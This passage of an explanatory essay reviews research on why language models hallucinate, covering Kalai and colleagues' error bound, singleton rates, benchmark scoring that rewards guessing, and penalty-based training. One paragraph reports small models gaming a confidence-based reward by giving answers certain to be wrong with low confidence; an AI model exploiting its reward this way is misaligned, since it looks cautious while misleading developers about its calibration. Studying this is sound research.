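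The wording of the request still mattered. In Opper's *Please present to me a simple message containing a seahorse emoji*, the same five models and Kimi K2.5 had to choose between "Present the seahorse emoji" and "This is not an option". All six chose to present it, though Claude and Sonar Pro noted that no such emoji exists. Kimi called a squid the seahorse emoji. The second option was so oddly worded that these choices are weak evidence of how the models would answer freely. These models are also older than GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4, which may behave differently.

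### Changing the ratio or removing a word

If blending causes an error, the error should become more common as the competing association gets stronger, even if the model has seen the right answer just as often. Missing knowledge alone would not explain that change. The experiments with invented facts support blending, but a test on ordinary facts would be more convincing. Researchers could search a public training text for questions whose right answers appear equally often with the question's key words, then check whether errors are more common when a wrong answer appears with those words more often.

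In the question about an African researcher in machine learning, removing "machine learning" from the prompt should make "Yoshua Bengio" much less likely, because those words produce the association. Removing "African" should change little, because that word had almost no effect on the answer. The second result alone would not be enough, since it would also occur if the model had never learned of any African researcher in the field. The test should therefore use only questions for which the model can give a correct name when prompted another way.

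## Why false statements may arise under any architecture

Kalai and colleagues argue that a language model would still produce false statements after pretraining even if it had none of the faults described so far. Such a model would work out each answer before writing it, keep its associations separate, and never fill a slot in a template just because the slot was there. But some facts follow no pattern, so if they were missing from its training data, the model couldn't distinguish the true versions from the false ones.

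### Judging answers and writing them

Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible responses into a set V of valid ones, which includes "I don't know", and a set E of errors. The model's error rate is the total probability it assigns to E. They assume the training text contains no errors, since errors in it would probably only raise the rate.

They then define a second task, called Is-It-Valid. A classifier receives one response at a time and has to label it valid or invalid. Half of the responses come from the same source as the training text, and half are random picks from E. Any language model can serve as the classifier. It accepts a response if it gives that response a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and otherwise rejects it. The theorem links the two tasks:

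error rate ≥ 2 × (share of responses misclassified) − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the responses it accepts and how often those responses occur in the source text.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. When the classifier accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, but the error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the classification test, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. The classifier can also reject valid responses. If δ is small, the model gives all the rejected responses together about as much probability as they have in the source text. At most |V|/|E| of that probability can be on valid responses, because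 there are at most |V| of them and each has at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be on errors.

Take a question about one person's birthday. Suppose the source always gives the date, so there are 364 errors and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". Three possible models give these results:

| What the model does | Misclassified | δ | Lowest error rate the theorem allows | Actual error rate |
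|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives all 365 dates equal probability | 50% | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Always gives the right date | 0% | 0 | No limit | 0% |
| Always abstains | 50% | 1 | No limit | 0% |

The model that always abstains can't identify the right date either, but it avoids errors by being badly calibrated, since it always outputs "I don't know", a response that never appears in the source.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small. Kalai and colleagues show that if δ is not zero, the model could improve its training score just by scaling the probabilities of all the accepted responses up or down. A sufficiently flexible model should therefore learn to remove the gap. They also cite OpenAI's data showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning.

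### Facts that appear once

The theorem implies many errors only where the classification task is hard. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to recognise a misspelling it has never seen. Birthdays are harder to classify because a person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, so a model can't tell whether a date is correct for someone absent from its training data.

Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how often a model will face a fact it has never seen. The number of items that occur exactly once in a sample, divided by the size of the sample, estimates the chance that the next item will be new. For facts in training text, they call this fraction the singleton rate.

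Suppose a training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 800 are about famous people, each mentioned several times, and 200 are about people mentioned only once, perhaps in an obituary. The singleton rate is therefore 20%, and about 20% of further statements from the same source would be about people who are not in the training text. The model can only guess their birthdays, and a guess is right one time in 365. If the model states birthdays for such people as often as the source does, about 20% of its statements will be false.

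The exact result has some corrections. For N training examples and 364 wrong dates per person, it holds with a probability of at least 99% that

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With 1,000 statements, the correction for sample size is greater than 1, so the theorem gives no useful lower bound on the error rate. With 100 million statements, a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0, the bound is 18.0%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate in this case would be at most about 20.1%, so unseen birthdays alone don't force a model to do much worse than the bound. Most countries' capitals appear many times in training text, and models rarely get them wrong.

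Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on very simple models trained on film records that listed an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate, the share of facts seen only once, rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The singleton rate therefore roughly predicts how often such errors occur. The errors took the form of spliced records because each model generated the next item based only on the one before it. The year depended only on the genre, for example, so a drama could easily get the year of a different drama.

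Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned small transformers on invented biographies. For the T5-Small model, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training cut hallucination by about 40%, with little change in accuracy on direct questions. The repetition raised miscalibration by making the model overconfident about those biographies, so the drop is consistent with the theorem. But in two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8% to 10%. Unlike GPT-2, T5 reads its whole input in both directions before it writes. So architecture can influence how many errors a model makes, even if it can't remove the statistical cause.

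### What the argument doesn't require

The proof assigns one probability to each whole response, so it applies whatever order the model writes in. A diffusion model that fits the same text also has no information about a birthday that doesn't appear in it. The proof assumes that questions come from the same distribution in training and in use, so errors can arise without new kinds of question. Kalai and colleagues list out-of-distribution prompts as a separate cause of additional errors.

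Some errors come from a model's design. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the previous two. Suppose it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", where the only valid completions are "her mind" and "his mind" respectively. In both cases, the model predicts the next word from "out of" alone, so it must give "her" the same probability. If the two prompts are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. A transformer can avoid this error by using the pronoun at the start of the sentence.

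References to publications are an awkward case for the singleton argument. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the work published in *Nature*, that papers and books tend to appear in many places, such as CVs, web pages and other papers' reference lists. Their singleton rate should therefore be low, yet models are well known for inventing references. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database would. This is consistent with the theorem, but it leaves much of the explanation to mechanisms inside the model, such as templates and failed recall.

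### Tests that reward guessing

A model could learn after pretraining to abstain when it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages this. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, an answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores higher than abstaining unless p is zero.

Now suppose that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is

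p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is positive when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So t is the break-even confidence. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. An answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain. At 80%, it scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should answer.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, may score it lower than a fair answer that contains factual errors. Developers choose training methods and models partly by such scores, so a method that reduces false answers can appear to make a model worse.

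In the *Nature* paper, they compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, first without instructions about scoring and then with the instruction to guess whenever unsure:

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no instruction | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no instruction | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
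| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it gives more than three times as many false answers. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate than o4-mini, but its rate of false answers rises from 20.8% to 76.7%, although the instruction can't have removed any facts from the model. If its other answers stayed the same, only about 9% of GPT-5-mini's extra answers were right, so it had mostly been abstaining on questions it couldn't answer.

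### What happens when the scoring changes

Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question. They tested the idea with a simple way of reducing hallucinations. The model answers twice, compares the two answers and abstains if they disagree. These are the results for four models on SimpleQA:

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated: one answer | Accuracy, no rule stated: with the check | Score with a one-point penalty, rule stated: one answer | Score with a one-point penalty, rule stated: with the check |
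|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowers accuracy but raises the score when wrong answers lose a point. Stating the penalty also helps, and without the check it raised GPT-5's penalised score from 0.05 to 0.18. Kalai and colleagues report that the check helps under open rubrics even when errors carry no penalty, but there they tested a different method, in which the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

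Stating the rule was not enough to make the models cautious. When the penalty for a wrong answer was three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had answered nothing.

Other researchers have added the penalty to training. In the usual version, a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ, which gives a break-even confidence of λ/(1 + λ). *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that each value of λ trains a model for only one level of caution. TruthRL, for example, uses λ = 1, which sets the threshold at 50% for every user. The 2026 paper proposes a method that lets the user set the target and reports that the method largely preserves the model's general abilities.

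A reward based only on correctness also treats all wrong answers alike, whether the model's confidence was 20% or 90%. *CalibraRL* (2026) found many wrong answers with a confidence above 0.8, and argues that the reward should penalise these more. But a reward that depends on confidence can have side effects. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a model could sometimes get a higher reward by giving an answer that was sure to be wrong and attaching a low confidence to it. "I don't know" was such an answer, because the scoring counted it as wrong. Two small models abstained more where their accuracy was lower, and the paper concludes that they were mostly exploiting the reward, though their behaviour resembled the caution that developers want.

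### Are hallucinations guesses?

Scott Alexander argues in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (2026) that the word "hallucination" makes guessing, an ordinary strategy, look like madness. A student who doesn't know who invented the cotton gin could write "Thomas Edison" and would occasionally get such a question right. Most students would be too embarrassed to invent a whole essay with sources, but a model has no such shame. On this view, a base model always guesses, and chatbots sometimes don't because companies train them out of guessing until the rate is acceptable.

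The comparison works well for DeepSeek's three different birthdays for Kalai. It is less accurate about pretraining, which penalizes a model for any probability it puts on the wrong next token, although Alexander says wrong guesses go unpunished there. A model that gives 365 dates equal probability has represented its ignorance correctly. The false statement appears only when decoding picks one date and the text presents it as fact.

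Alexander also says that features related to deception are active while a model hallucinates, and he originally called his post "Lies, Not Hallucinations". Friends talked him out of the title because the model has no better answer to hide. That is true when the model is asked for a birthday that was not in its training data, but not for every error. Simhi and colleagues found wrong answers where the model's probabilities showed little doubt, even though the same model could reliably answer the questions correctly. "Guess" is a poor description of those errors.

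### Objections

The most obvious objection is that a system can avoid false answers by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues agree, and say hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program with a fixed database of questions and a calculator could answer the questions it covers and respond "I don't know" to all others. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) therefore treats the real problem as coverage, meaning how many questions a system can answer correctly without ever giving a false answer.

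Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, argue that limited memory makes false statements hard to avoid even when the model has seen every true fact and may abstain on everything else. The model still has to distinguish those facts from a vast number of similar false statements. Suppose the facts are random and the model has B bits of memory for each one. Guo and Li prove that the most efficient strategy assigns the same high confidence to every fact and to a fraction 2⁻ᴮ of the false statements. This fraction is about 3% with 5 bits per fact and about 0.1% with 10 bits. No confidence threshold can then remove these false statements without removing the facts too.

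Small transformers trained to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters gave some false strings the same high confidence as true ones. The models had to judge strings, not write answers, and real facts are seldom as patternless as random letters. Still, the result explains how a model could be confidently wrong even if it had seen every fact in training, which the singleton argument can't do.

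Another criticism, made by Das and Srivastava (2026) in *Innovation*, concerns the assumptions of an earlier theorem by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which the 2025 paper extends. Under those assumptions, a statement is true if it belongs to the source of the training text, and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. A real model can often estimate which unseen statements are more likely to be true. For example, a Polish surname makes Warsaw a more likely birthplace than Lima. The 2025 paper allows for learnable patterns in general, but its singleton result still assumes that the right answer is chosen at random.

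Das and Srivastava also show that the essential condition in this framework is "innovation", not calibration. Innovation is the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. If all the training statements are true, every false statement must be new. If true statements are rare among the unseen ones and the model can't distinguish them from false ones, a model that produces new statements will almost certainly produce false ones. Giving up calibration therefore helps only if the model also stops producing new statements, as when it abstains or repeats its training text.

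Russ Abbott, in a blog post about the 2025 paper, accepts its explanation of the errors but rejects its remedy. Pretraining text has no labels for true and false, so Abbott sees no reason to expect models to tell them apart, any more than a 3D printer can judge whether the objects it makes are useful. This describes the pretraining objective fairly, but a model trained only to predict text can still learn something about truth, because true statements follow patterns too. Later training can use what the model has learned, as GPT-5-mini's well-placed abstentions suggest.

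Scoring every response as right, wrong or unanswered also ignores how much harm an error does. *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (Reiter, 2025) gives the example of a program that summarises a medical consultation. If it falsely reports that the patient was vomiting, the patient may get the wrong care, while the same mistake about the patient's wife probably matters less. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Stating the penalty for an error makes the scoring clear, but someone still has to decide how large the penalty should be.

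### Where the predictions differ

The theorem is about how often errors occur, not which error a model makes or at which token. It implies that a base model will give false titles for some obscure dissertations, but not that the titles will sound like machine learning theses. Templates and blending can explain the content of these titles, and a weak internal signal for abstaining can explain why the model answers at all. In most cases, the statistical account is compatible with these mechanisms.

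Failed recall and blending give reason to expect errors even on facts that appear often in training, whereas the singleton argument does not. In the study by Calderon and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall some encoded facts even from the most visited Wikipedia pages. Facts on such pages probably appear in many other places, so few of them should be singletons.

For facts the model has never seen, the statistical account predicts that neither the order of writing nor extra time will produce more right answers, except by luck. Only the share of abstentions can change, and the statistical account provides no reason for that share to depend on whether the unknown city comes first or last in the sentence. The planning account, by contrast, predicts more false answers when the city comes last.

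Penalties could help separate guesses from other errors. If a model guesses because wrong answers carry no penalty, its false guesses should disappear when the prompt states a high enough one. An error that comes from blending may remain, because the model gives the wrong answer a high probability. The negative scores at penalties of three and nine points show that many false answers remain, but the models may also have applied the rule badly. Researchers could check this in a model with public weights by measuring the probability of each remaining false answer. If most of the probabilities are below the stated threshold, the model is still guessing when it shouldn't. If most are above it, changing the penalty won't be enough.
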